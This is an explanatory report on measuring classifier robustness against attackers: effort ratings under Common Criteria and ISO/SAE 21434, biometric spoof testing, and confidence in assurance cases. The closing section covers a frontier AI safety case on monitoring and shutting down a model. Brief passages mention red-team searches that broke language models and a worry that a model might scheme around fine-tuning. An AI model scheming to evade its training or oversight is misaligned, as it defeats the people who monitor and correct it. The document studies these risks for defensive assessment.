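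Most classifiers have no secret either. Once someone finds a change that works against a deterministic classifier, anyone can reuse it with almost no computation. A claim that covers every attacker with a budget of $t$ is therefore false if even one such change exists.

An assessor can still use the same form of claim but limit it to the attacks tested, such as "the listed attacks, with at most 4,000 runs of the system per image, succeeded on 54% of test images." Someone can refute this claim by repeating the test, but it sets no limit on what other attacks could achieve. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell mostly because of a better gradient calculation, so limiting computing time alone would not have made the original figure reliable. The next section considers whether ratings of an attacker's effort, which also count expertise and knowledge, avoid this problem.

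### Matching the quantity to the situation

Some attackers run someone else's script without adapting it to the target system. The script produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so its success rate is a meaningful probability until the attackers get a new script. The assessor should measure that rate over as many attempts as the system allows.

Accidents and attacks can also combine, as when an attacker waits for fog. Brown and Cox note that such an attacker's success rate depends on how long they can wait. Suppose a small alteration to a road sign fools a classifier only in fog, and each day has an independent 5% chance of fog. An attacker who has to act on a given day has a 5% chance of success, while one who can wait up to 30 days has a 79% chance. The relevant figure is therefore worst-case robustness in each kind of weather or, if the attacker can't wait, the average of those figures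 weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs.

| Situation | Who chooses the input? | Can they retry? | Can they learn from results? | Can they choose the victim? | Quantity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Nobody | Exposure repeats by chance | No | No | Failure probability under the measured noise, averaged over the operational profile |
| Careless user | A user who isn't looking for errors | Yes | Not how to cause errors | No | Failure rate on a sample of real users' inputs |
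| Scripted attacker | A fixed script | Yes | No | Often | Success rate of each known script over the allowed attempts, measured again when new scripts appear |
| Informed attacker | Someone who searches for errors | Yes | Yes | Often | Worst-case robustness over all the changes the attacker can make, with certificates as the lower bound and robust accuracy as the upper bound |
| Accident plus attacker | Chance sets the conditions, and the attacker chooses the change | Yes | Yes | Yes, by waiting for the right conditions | Worst-case robustness in each condition, averaged over conditions if the attacker can't wait, and otherwise the lowest value |

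## Can a rating of attack effort stand in for the probability of an attack?

When engineers can't estimate the probability of an attack, they often rate the effort it would take instead, assuming that easy attacks are more likely than hard ones. But the probability also depends on who wants to attack and how much effort they will put in, which the rating doesn't include. A rating can still support the narrower claim that attackers who put in less than a stated level of effort will probably fail.

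### Measuring security by effort

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed applying the mathematics of reliability engineering to security. Reliability engineers ask how long a system will run before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with effort, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Effort includes money, skill and working hours, even hours spent practising on a different system. Measuring effort also works for attacks in which time matters little, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

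If $E$ is the effort that the next breach will take, the security function is

$$R(e)=\Pr[E>e],$$

the chance that the system still holds after attackers have spent an effort of $e$. The chance of a breach within a year also depends on $X$, the total effort that attackers spend in that year. If $X$ is independent of $E$, then

$$\Pr[\text{breach within a year}]=1-\operatorname{mean}[R(X)].$$

Suppose that $R(e)=\exp(-e/100)$, with effort in hours, so that a breach takes 100 hours on average. If attackers spend 10 hours a year on the system, the chance of a breach that year is about 10%. If they spend 300 hours, it is 95%. An effort rating gives information about $R$ but not about $X$, the effort attackers spend. Littlewood and colleagues left $X$ aside because it is hard to observe and varies between applications, and because they thought resistance to a given effort was a more natural property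 of a system. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since attackers may put more effort into systems that look easy to break.

The exponential curve in this example assumes the same chance of success in every hour. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons for that chance to fall or rise over time. It would fall because attackers try their most promising ideas first, and rise because they learn from their failures. For example, an attacker who has ruled out 900 of 1,000 possible passwords has a 1 in 100 chance with the next guess, compared with 1 in 1,000 at the start. The two effects might cancel out, but we would need data to know whether they do.

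$R(e)$ might also never fall to zero. For example, if a classifier has a certificate for an input, no amount of effort will find an error within the certified distance of that input, but the attacker can still make a larger change.

### What the experiments found

Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, tried to collect such data by letting 13 final-year computer engineering students attack a university computer network over seven weeks while other people used it normally. The students had ordinary accounts and physical access to 22 workstations, but not to the shared server. They submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

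The most common attack was to restart a workstation in a mode that gave the user full control of it. Nine students tried this and all succeeded, and seven of them went on to gain control of the whole system. Six ran a publicly available password-guessing program, and four reported success. About two thirds of the attack methods were standard ones, which the students mostly knew beforehand. The system's owner hardly noticed the experiment, so an estimate of attack frequency based on the owner's observations would have been far too low.

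Measuring effort was harder than collecting breaches. Olovsson and colleagues had no clear way to combine working hours, skill, computing time and the use of published software into one number. Although they had chosen students with similar training, one spent much longer than most on the restart attack because he had to find the details in manuals. Some students underestimated their hours, and some left out time spent planning. These problems arose with one system and a small group of attackers who had agreed to keep records, so the effort of unknown attackers will be even harder to estimate.

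Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases, in which they learn about the system, then try standard attacks, then invent new ones. Jonsson and Olovsson expected few breaches in the first and last phases. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which suggests that reliability methods could work there. This result supports using a probability for attackers who run known scripts, as the previous section recommended, but not for attackers who invent new attacks.

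In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues modelled the expected time to break into a system component from its known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. They used the model to help estimate how much a set of security improvements reduced the risk to an industrial control system. Assessors can look up known vulnerabilities for standard software, but nobody has a list of the errors specific to a newly trained classifier.

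### How evaluators rate an attack

Rating schemes replace the distribution of effort with a score. The score in Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, is called attack potential. According to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), the scheme's evaluation manual has the same technical content as the international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022.

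The score combines five factors:

- **Elapsed time** is the total time an attacker needs to find a weakness, develop an attack and carry it out.
- **Expertise** is general skill. A proficient person is familiar with the security of this type of product, and an expert also understands its inner workings and the techniques for creating new attacks.
- **Knowledge of the product** ranges from public information to details that only a few people hold.
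- **Window of opportunity** covers how much access the attack requires, which also affects the risk of detection.
- **Equipment** covers the hardware and software needed.

The 2017 edition of the manual, version 3.1, gives these points:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
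| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The evaluator adds the points and looks up the total. Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability testing, VAN.1 to VAN.5. At the lowest level, evaluators only search public sources for known weaknesses, while at the two highest they analyze the design methodically. At each level they act as an attacker with a given attack potential, and the product fails if that attacker could break it.

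| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels at which the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.3 to VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.4 and VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

If a weakness takes more effort to exploit than the certification level covers, evaluators report it as a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass. A product certified at VAN.3 may therefore have a known weakness that an attacker with Moderate potential could exploit. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) states that evaluators need not test beyond the assumed attack potential. So passing is a claim about what happens if an attacker of a certain strength tries, and involves no estimate of how many such attackers exist.

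A failure probability can help set one of the five factors. Common Criteria allows evaluators to extrapolate from an initial test to how many attempts an attacker would probably need. Suppose that random changes to an input fool a classifier once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker then needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which takes about eight hours at ten seconds each and adds no points to the product's rating. At one success in a million, the same attack takes almost a year, which adds 19 points. With 100 accounts working in parallel, it takes three and a half days, which adds one point. The calculation is valid only for an attacker who tries changes at random, so someone who can search for errors may need far less time.

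### Ratings for road vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles published in 2021, uses attack feasibility ratings with four ranks. As *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains, the rank is high if an attack path takes low effort, medium for medium effort, low for high effort and very low for very high effort. Assessors can determine the rank in three ways:

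- They can add up attack potential. The example tables in the standard's annex use almost the same points as the Common Criteria table, and totals up to 13 are high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low.
- They can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method for scoring software flaws. Its exploitability score multiplies values for the attacker's route, the complexity of the attack, the access rights needed and whether a user has to do something. In the mapping that TH Nürnberg, a German university of applied sciences, reproduces from the standard, a score of 2.96 to 3.89 is high, 2.00 to 2.95 medium, 1.06 to 1.99 low and 0.12 to 1.05 very low.
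- They can look only at the attacker's route. An attack over a long-distance network is high, one from an adjacent network medium, one that requires local access low and one that requires physical access very low.

The assessor then combines the feasibility rank with the impact of a successful attack. The annex gives this example of a risk matrix, which a company may replace with its own:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
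|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The manufacturer uses the risk value in deciding how to treat a risk. Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that the manufacturer sets a "cybersecurity goal" if it decides to reduce the risk, and writes a "cybersecurity claim" if it decides to share or retain it. A rank that is too low can therefore lead a manufacturer to accept a risk that it would otherwise have reduced.

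### Two attacks on a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a car reads traffic signs with a camera and a classifier. One attacker designs printed material that makes the classifier misread a sign, and sticks it on a sign by the road. Another opens a parked car and installs a device that alters the images sent from the camera to the computer. The ratings below are illustrations, not measurements of a real product. The last two columns describe someone who repeats an attack after its inventor has published a template or kit.

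| Factor | Printed material, first attack | Camera feed, first attack | Printed material, with template | Camera feed, with kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A month, 4 | A month, 4 | A day, 0 | A week, 1 |
| Expertise | Expert, 6 | Expert, 6 | Layman, 0 | Proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge | Public, 0 | Restricted, 3 | Public, 0 | Public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, 1 | Moderate, 4 | Easy, 1 | Moderate, 4 |
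| Equipment | Standard, 0 | Specialised, 4 | Standard, 0 | Specialised, 4 |
| **Total** | **11** | **21** | **1** | **12** |
| Attack potential | Enhanced-Basic | High | Basic | Enhanced-Basic |
| Feasibility | High | Low | High | High |

If the impact is severe, the risk value is 5 for the first attack on a sign and 3 for the first attack on a camera feed.

The knowledge row assumes that the attacker can buy the same car and experiment on it. If a manufacturer claimed 11 points because the classifier's weights are a closely guarded secret, the total for the first attack on a sign would rise to 22 and its feasibility would drop to low. But adversarial examples often work on models other than the one the attacker studied, so the manufacturer would also have to show that attacks developed on a substitute fail. Most worst-case tests in the research literature give the attacker full access to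 the model, which amounts to awarding no points for secrecy.

The three ways of rating feasibility can disagree about the same attack. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has to touch the sign but never the car. CVSS describes routes into computers and has no natural category for changing what a camera sees, so the assessor has to choose the closest one. If the assessor treats the attack as physical access, the highest possible CVSS exploitability score is 0.91, which makes the feasibility very low. If the assessor treats standing near the road as more like being on an adjacent network, the score can reach 2.84, which makes it medium. Adding up attack potential gives a high feasibility. The risk value for the same sticker could therefore be 2, 4 or 5.

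### Why the points don't add up to a probability

The points rank the levels within each factor, but adding them also assumes that a point means the same thing in every factor. Needing an expert instead of a layman adds six points, and needing one to two months instead of one day adds about as many. The sum therefore treats a layman with several extra weeks as roughly equivalent to an expert, although many laymen would not succeed however long they had. Common Criteria acknowledges that the factors are not independent and that expertise or equipment can often replace time. If an attack can be carried out in several ways, evaluators use the one with the lowest total.

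Two attacks with the same total can also attract very different numbers of people. An attack that takes a layman four months with easy access scores 14 points, the same as one that takes an expert a day with restricted information, easy access and specialised equipment. Few laymen will work on an attack for four months, but a criminal group could quickly hire an expert.

Another difficulty is that the vehicle standard's time scale gives the same 17 points to any time over one month and up to six months. If the expert in the illustration takes five weeks instead of four to design the printed material, the total rises from 11 to 24 and the feasibility rating drops from high to low. On the Common Criteria scale, the extra week adds only three points.

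Multiplying ranks or combining them in a matrix adds the problems that Cox described for threat and vulnerability, since attackers prefer the weaknesses that do the most harm. The risk values 1 to 5 also show only order, so a risk of 4 isn't twice a risk of 2, and a manufacturer can't add the values of ten threats to find a car's total risk.

#### The second attack is cheaper

Elapsed time includes the time spent discovering the attack, so the rating measures the first attacker's effort. In the illustration, the expert spends a month designing the printed material, and each later attacker spends a day. Littlewood and colleagues noted in 1993 that some vulnerabilities allow many further breaches with little effort after the first. In the table, publication cuts the total for the sign from 11 to 1 and for the camera feed from 21 to 12.

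Far more people can now carry out the sign attack, but its rank and risk value stay the same because its feasibility was already high. The camera feed's feasibility rises from low to high, and its risk value from 3 to 5. Under Common Criteria, a product evaluated at VAN.2 could pass with the first version of the sign attack as a residual vulnerability but would fail once someone published the template, even though the product had not changed.

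Evaluators of smartcards already give separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it. Assessors of classifiers could do the same, and the points for repeating an attack would matter more for widely used systems. The Swedish certification body requires a new search of public vulnerability databases if the last one was done 30 days or more before the final report. This catches recently published vulnerabilities before certification, but a car may stay on the road for many years afterwards.

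#### Motive is missing

Common Criteria describes attack potential as "a function of expertise, resources and motivation", but motivation is not one of the five factors. According to the manual, motivation might indicate how likely an attack is, how valuable the target is, or how much skill and money the attacker will bring. It is therefore difficult to derive a probability from motivation, except when an attack is imminent or nobody wants to attack. Whoever writes the requirements for a type of product may quantify it if they know enough about where people will use the product.

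Motive could make the camera attack more likely than the sign attack, even though the sign is the easier target. As discussed in the previous sections, there is little financial reason to alter a sign. But if a car automatically limits its speed according to the signs it reads, its owner might pay for a camera device. The owner has unlimited access to the car and only needs to plug in a kit, so the attack would score at most 4 points, all for equipment. A rating that assumes a stranger breaking into a parked car would not apply to this attack.

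#### Raters can differ by one level

The Common Criteria guidelines are meant to "help remove some of the subjectivity" from the rating, but some remains, and a small difference in judgement can change the result. The first camera attack, for example, scores 21 points, which makes its feasibility low. With the vehicle standard's time scale, there are ten ways to move one of its factors up or down by one level. Five of these change the feasibility to medium, three change it to very low, and two leave it low.

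Suppose two raters work independently, and for each factor each has a 60% chance of choosing the level in the table, a 20% chance of choosing one level higher and a 20% chance of choosing one level lower. They will arrive at the same feasibility rank only about 31% of the time. These error rates are invented, and training or shared examples may reduce them. A manufacturer can test its own raters by having several of them rate the same attacks without discussion. If the ranks differ, the assurance case should give the range of ranks.

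### What AI does to the score

AI systems that write code, search for weaknesses or explain technical documents could reduce the points for time, expertise and knowledge, but they do much less to reduce those for access and equipment. Suppose an assistant allows a proficient person to develop the camera device in a week instead of a month. The total falls from 21 to 15, and the feasibility rises from low to medium. If the assistant can also work out the restricted details from public sources, the total falls to 12, the same as for someone with a published kit. The 8 points for access and equipment remain, because the attacker still has to get into the car with the right tools.

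If anyone can query a classifier over the internet, the points in its attack-effort rating may come entirely from time, expertise and knowledge. Such a rating can go out of date much faster than one that depends on a locked door.

FAR.AI's results for language models, described earlier, show that automation and expertise can replace each other. Expert guidance made each attempt about 12 times as productive on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the random search still broke both. An attacker with little skill and enough computing time can therefore make up for a low success rate by trying more often, although two other models withstood both searches.

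Common Criteria allows for this kind of change in general terms. According to its manual, information and sophisticated attack tools on the internet may substantially increase an attacker's attack potential. Evaluators may also adjust the point values for a type of technology, with guidance from the authority that oversees them. A rater could use this flexibility to account for AI assistance by scoring each attack twice, once for an attacker without AI tools and once for an attacker with the best publicly available ones, and recording the date. The second score would have to come from experiments, because the time an unaided expert takes is a poor guide to how long an assisted beginner would need.

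The hours AISI's experts took to break language models, described earlier, could serve as the elapsed time in a rating of this kind, but the rating would still need a separate entry for the testers' expertise.

### A precedent from biometrics

People who test fingerprint readers and face recognition systems have a similar problem, because they can't know how often someone will present a fake. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing such systems against fakes, testers don't need to estimate this frequency. They measure the error rate separately for each type of fake and use the highest rate as the result.

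Here is an invented test of a face recognition system.

| Type of fake | Presentations | Accepted as real | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Video on a phone | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All together | 700 | 29 | 4.1% |

The 4.1% figure depends on how many fakes of each type the testers happened to make. If they had used 1,000 photographs instead of 300 and the error rate for photographs had stayed the same, the figure would have been 2.6%, but the system would be no harder to fool. An attacker who knows the results will use a mask, so the relevant figure is the 20% for masks.

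Within one type of fake, success varies with lighting, angle and the quality of the copy, so testers can estimate the probability of success by sampling. The attacker chooses the type, so testers take the highest probability across types. They can also group the fakes by attack potential and report the highest error rate in each group. For example, fakes requiring Basic potential might succeed at most 2% of the time and those requiring Moderate potential at most 20%. Each figure is a probability of success given the effort required, and does not depend on how many people will try.

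The same design would suit the traffic-sign classifier. Testers could attach each type of printed material to real signs, drive past in different weather, and report each type's error rate along with the effort it took to make. They would need enough trials of every type, since pooling the results would hide the worst one. If ten types each succeeded 5% of the time and had 100 trials each, the highest measured rate would average about 8.6%. This overestimate errs on the side of caution, and new trials of the type with the highest rate would remove it.

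The biometric method shares the main weakness of robust accuracy, because its maximum covers only the types of fake that the testers thought of. An attacker who finds a new way to deceive the camera, or improves a known type of fake, can succeed at a higher rate than any in the report. The laboratory's masks may also be worse than a professional forger's.

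## How should a robustness claim be written in an assurance case?

A robustness figure supports an assurance case only if an argument connects it to a claim about the system. Probably the fullest such argument for accidental failures is in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which starts with a classifier's errors around single images and ends with the safety of a whole robot. The paper's template leaves the security part undeveloped, so a claim about attackers needs a different argument.

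### From small cells to a system target

Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong when inputs arrive according to the operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and add up what each cell contributes:

$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Here $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that an input in that cell causes an error. The method has four steps:

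1. Choose cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The distance between the closest examples with different labels shows how small that is.
2. Estimate each cell's share of the operational profile by smoothing the collected data into a continuous density.
3. Estimate each cell's failure probability by drawing random inputs from it, using splitting if errors are rare.
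4. Multiply the two figures for each cell, add up the results and calculate an upper confidence bound.

Four large, invented cells are enough to show the arithmetic for a classifier that recognises stop signs, although real cells are tiny neighbourhoods of single images.

| Conditions | Share of signs | Misreadings per million signs | Contribution per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 70% | 10 | 7 |
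| Rain | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Night | 9% | 300 | 27 |
| Snow | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| **All** | **100%** | | **74** |

The result is 74 misreadings per million signs, or about 0.7 in 10,000.

Dong and colleagues judge whether a classifier's error rate is low enough by using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. Suppose that a car drives through a stop sign only if the classifier misreads the sign and the sign is also missing from the car's map. If the manufacturer tolerates one such event in 10 million signs, and the map lacks one sign in 1,000, the classifier may misread at most one in 10,000, assuming the two failures are independent. The tolerable rate for the whole system must be set separately, and Dong and colleagues suggest basing it on the performance of people who do the same job.

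### How well the method worked

The space of possible images has too many cells to examine them all. Cutting each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph into just five ranges would give more than $10^{2000}$ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a neural network, estimate the density of the compressed images, and test a sample of cells around known images. The cells have a radius of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for small photographs (CIFAR-10).

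| Network | Errors on unchanged test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the errors on unchanged photographs but cut the estimated failure probability by two thirds. The 31.5% figure is plausible because the ordinary network in *PRBench* failed on 38% of uniform random changes at the same radius.

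The estimates for digits look too low, as they are 50 to 120 times smaller than the error rates on unchanged test images. Dong and colleagues' weighting seems to count common images twice, though they attribute the low figures to an uneven operational profile. If the images already come from the operational profile, common kinds appear more often in the sample, and the method then also gives them more weight. Suppose 90% of images are of a common kind and 10% are of a rare kind, both kinds fill equal volumes of the compressed space, and the network always fails on the rare kind and never on the common kind. The true failure probability is 10%, but the weighted estimate is 1.2%.

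A two-dimensional example shows another weakness. The network misclassified 1.8% of test points, but the method gave a failure probability of 0.489% with an upper bound of 0.490%. If both figures refer to the same input distribution, the 1.8% directly estimates the same probability and is far above the upper bound. One likely cause is that Dong and colleagues label cells without data with the network's own majority answer, so a region where the network is consistently wrong counts as error-free.

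They also applied the method to two robots:

- A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as pipes and gas tanks. Adversarial training lowered its average precision, a measure of how well it detects objects, from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images, but also lowered the estimated failure probability.
- A real wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can make a system less reliable.

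They did not compare either robot with a numerical system target. For the underwater vehicle, they proposed basing one on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found that data on it was lacking. The best check on the method comes from a third system, a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. For that system, the estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 plain random samples.

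### What an attacker would break

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, and several of them are already doubtful without an attacker. For example, they assume that the collected data follow the operational profile, although developers often collect equal numbers of each category. An attacker makes at least four of the assumptions false:

- The data represent future inputs. An attacker chooses inputs that the data do not represent.
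- Inputs within a cell are equally likely. An attacker looks for the one input in the cell that causes an error.
- A cell's failure probability is independent of its share of the profile. An attacker prefers the cells where the classifier fails.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell. An attacker looks for the exceptions.

In the invented table, an attacker who can only wait for snow raises the failure rate from 74 to 2,000 per million. An attacker who can also search within a cell succeeds whenever the cell contains an error. Dong and colleagues report a digit for which the ordinary network's failure probability within 0.3 was about $6\times10^{-19}$. An attack found an error at 0.315, just outside the cell, and a formal verifier could not prove that the cell contained no errors.

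### Two claims for a traffic-sign classifier

The manufacturer therefore needs separate claims for accidents and attacks. All the details in these two examples are invented. The reliability claim could read:

> "When the car approaches a stop sign on a public road in the listed countries, and nobody has altered the sign to cause an error, the classifier misreads it with a probability below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. This claim applies to software version 4.2."

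Under the earlier rule for clean tests, the evidence would be about 30,000 trials without a misreading. Each trial should be a separate encounter with a sign, drawn from the roads, weather and times of day in the operational profile. A car takes many similar pictures as it approaches a sign, and Dong and colleagues count only the one in which an object first becomes visible.

Ordinary graffiti belongs in these trials, because the people who paint it aren't looking for the classifier's errors. The security claim covers people who are:

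> "The attacker can buy the same car and knows the classifier's weights. They can stick printed material on up to 10% of a sign's surface but cannot touch the target car. We ran the three attacks described in the test report on photographs of 2,000 different stop signs, and counted a sign as misread if any attack succeeded. The classifier read 1,640 signs correctly, or 82% (95% interval: 80.3% to 83.7%). A stronger attack could lower this figure. The first successful attack with printed material takes 11 points of effort (Enhanced-Basic), and repeating it with a published template takes 1 point (Basic). Altering the camera feed takes 21 points (High), and we did not test it."

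The test report should contain the items listed earlier for any robust accuracy figure. For a randomized classifier, the claim should also state who knows the seed and how many attempts the attacker gets.

| New finding | Reliability claim | Security claim |
|---|---|---|
| Another 30,000 clean trials on unaltered signs | Stronger | Unchanged |
| Snow on 20% of trips instead of 1% | Probably false | Needs new tests in snow |
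| A new attack that cuts robust accuracy to 50% | Unchanged | No longer useful |
| A published template for the printed material | Unchanged | Same accuracy, but the effort drops from 11 points to 1 |
| A retrained classifier | Needs new trials | Needs new attacks |

The second row follows from the invented table of weather conditions. If snow's share rises by 19 percentage points and clear daylight's falls by the same amount, the same classifier's misreadings rise from 74 to 452 per million, over four times the limit.

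The security claim describes the results of three named attacks, so a new attack does not make it false. But readers want to know whether the car resists attackers, and the claim supports a yes only if no feasible attack does much better than those three. The assurance case should state this condition separately. It is the weakest part of the argument, as the drop in DiffPure's robust accuracy from 71% to 47% showed.

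### Why not multiply by the chance of an attack?

A manufacturer may want a single number that covers both accidents and attacks. Suppose its analysts guess that one stop sign in a million carries material designed to fool the classifier. They multiply this rate by 18%, the share of signs on which the attacks succeeded, and get about 2 in 10 million, far below the limit of 1 in 10,000.

The 18% comes from a test, but the one in a million has no evidence behind it. If the analysts had guessed one in 1,000, the combined probability would have been 1.8 in 10,000 and the car would have failed. A new product has no record of attacks that could show which guess is better, so the combined probability has no support either.

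Multiplying by 18% is also wrong because it is a share of signs chosen at random, while attackers can choose a sign on which their material works, and they can choose one on a busy road. If there are 100,000 stop signs with equal traffic and every car misreads one of them, 1 in 100,000 encounters ends in a misreading. If that sign has 20 times the average traffic, the rate is 2 in 10,000, so a single sticker causes twice the misreadings allowed for the whole country.

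A conditional claim leaves out the guess and states what happens if someone attacks:

> "If an attacker of the kind described puts printed material on a stop sign of their choice, we expect the classifier to misread the sign. The car still stops if the sign is on its map."

Engineers can refute the second sentence by attacking a car on a test track, but no test can refute the guess about how many attackers there are. The wording also makes a gap in the fault tree easier to see. One sign in 1,000 is missing from the map, but an attacker can choose a missing sign, so multiplying by 1 in 1,000 would be wrong.

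The manufacturer can still work out how common attacks would have to be to reach the limit of 1 in 10,000 on their own. If every attack succeeds, that happens when one encounter in 10,000 involves an altered sign. The manufacturer can monitor reports from its cars and act well before that point. The assurance case then depends on the monitoring, which an auditor can inspect, rather than on a forecast of what attackers will do.

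### The probability in a claim and confidence in the claim

A reviewer who reads "below 1 in 10,000" also has to decide how strongly to believe it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish a probability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. A probability such as a failure rate can be part of the claim itself, and the argument then has to justify it. Confidence is an assessor's degree of belief that the whole claim is true. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging assurance cases, assessors check the logic and look for defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine the argument, before they put numbers on their confidence.

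The reliability claim for the stop-sign classifier involves three different numbers. The 1 in 10,000 describes the classifier. The 95% describes the sampling procedure and assumes that the trials were representative. An assessor who doubts that they were might be only 80% confident in the claim. Suppose that the classifier misreads 1 sign in 100 if the claim is false. The assessor should then expect a misreading rate of up to

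$$0.8\times0.0001+0.2\times0.01\approx0.0021,$$

or about 1 in 480, which is 20 times the claimed limit. Further clean trials on the same roads would hardly reduce this figure, because the doubt concerns other roads.

Confidence in a claim depends on confidence in the subclaims that support it. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low values for any large argument, whatever its structure. They now choose the rule according to how the subclaims relate to each other. The table below uses their example of three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

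| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts and subtract from 100% | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate part of the concerns, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| Each is independent evidence against the same concerns | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

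The choice of rule moves the answer from 55% to 99.7%, so a confidence figure means little unless the assessor explains it.

Averaging confidence across subclaims is risky in a security argument. Bloomfield and Rushby do this when subclaims cover separate hazards, and in one example they combine confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% into a weighted average of 90.5%. This is right if the system will face only one of the hazards and the weights are the chances of each. If it will face all three, the main claim is true only if every subclaim is, so confidence can't exceed 80%. An attacker can choose the path with the weakest argument, so an assessor who combines claims about attack paths should treat them as claims that must all be true.

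Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for combining independent evidence can be too cautious. Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, together they give 99.5%. The rule multiplies this by the confidence that they are independent. If that is 90%, the result is 89.55%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. Adding good evidence shouldn't reduce confidence, and even if the two overlap, the test results still support 95%.

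High confidence can also come mostly from what the assessor believed beforehand. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence that the software is correct is 99.5% if it passes a test and 59% if it fails. Their assumptions already imply 98.5% confidence before the test, and incorrect software would pass 33% of the time. They admit that the input numbers were "plucked from the air", but the same reasoning applies to attacks. If a weak attack fails, an assessor who already believed in the classifier will report high confidence, although the attack barely raised it.

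### Putting numbers on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence for a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most advanced general-purpose systems. They took part of a published template that argues that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and expanded it with hypothetical details. One claim was that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on three steps:

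| Step | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the new attack within one day | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 56% |

Multiplying the three gives 21.8%, and adding the doubts gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined this example and concluded that multiplication is exactly right here, because each step matters only if the previous ones succeeded, and the estimates already account for that.

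Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same calculation, a case with 100 components requires 99.95% confidence in each. They think such values would be very hard to reach, particularly for predictions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. They note that the requirement might be less severe if several independent arguments supported the same claim, or if the claim itself contained a probability.

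Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to obtain the numbers. They gave 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, the roles of different experts and asked them to estimate how likely eight defeaters of the template were to hold. The copies answered over up to five rounds, with a summary of the answers after each round. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 71% for the worry that cyber risks could outpace monitoring. The eighth, for the worry that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%.

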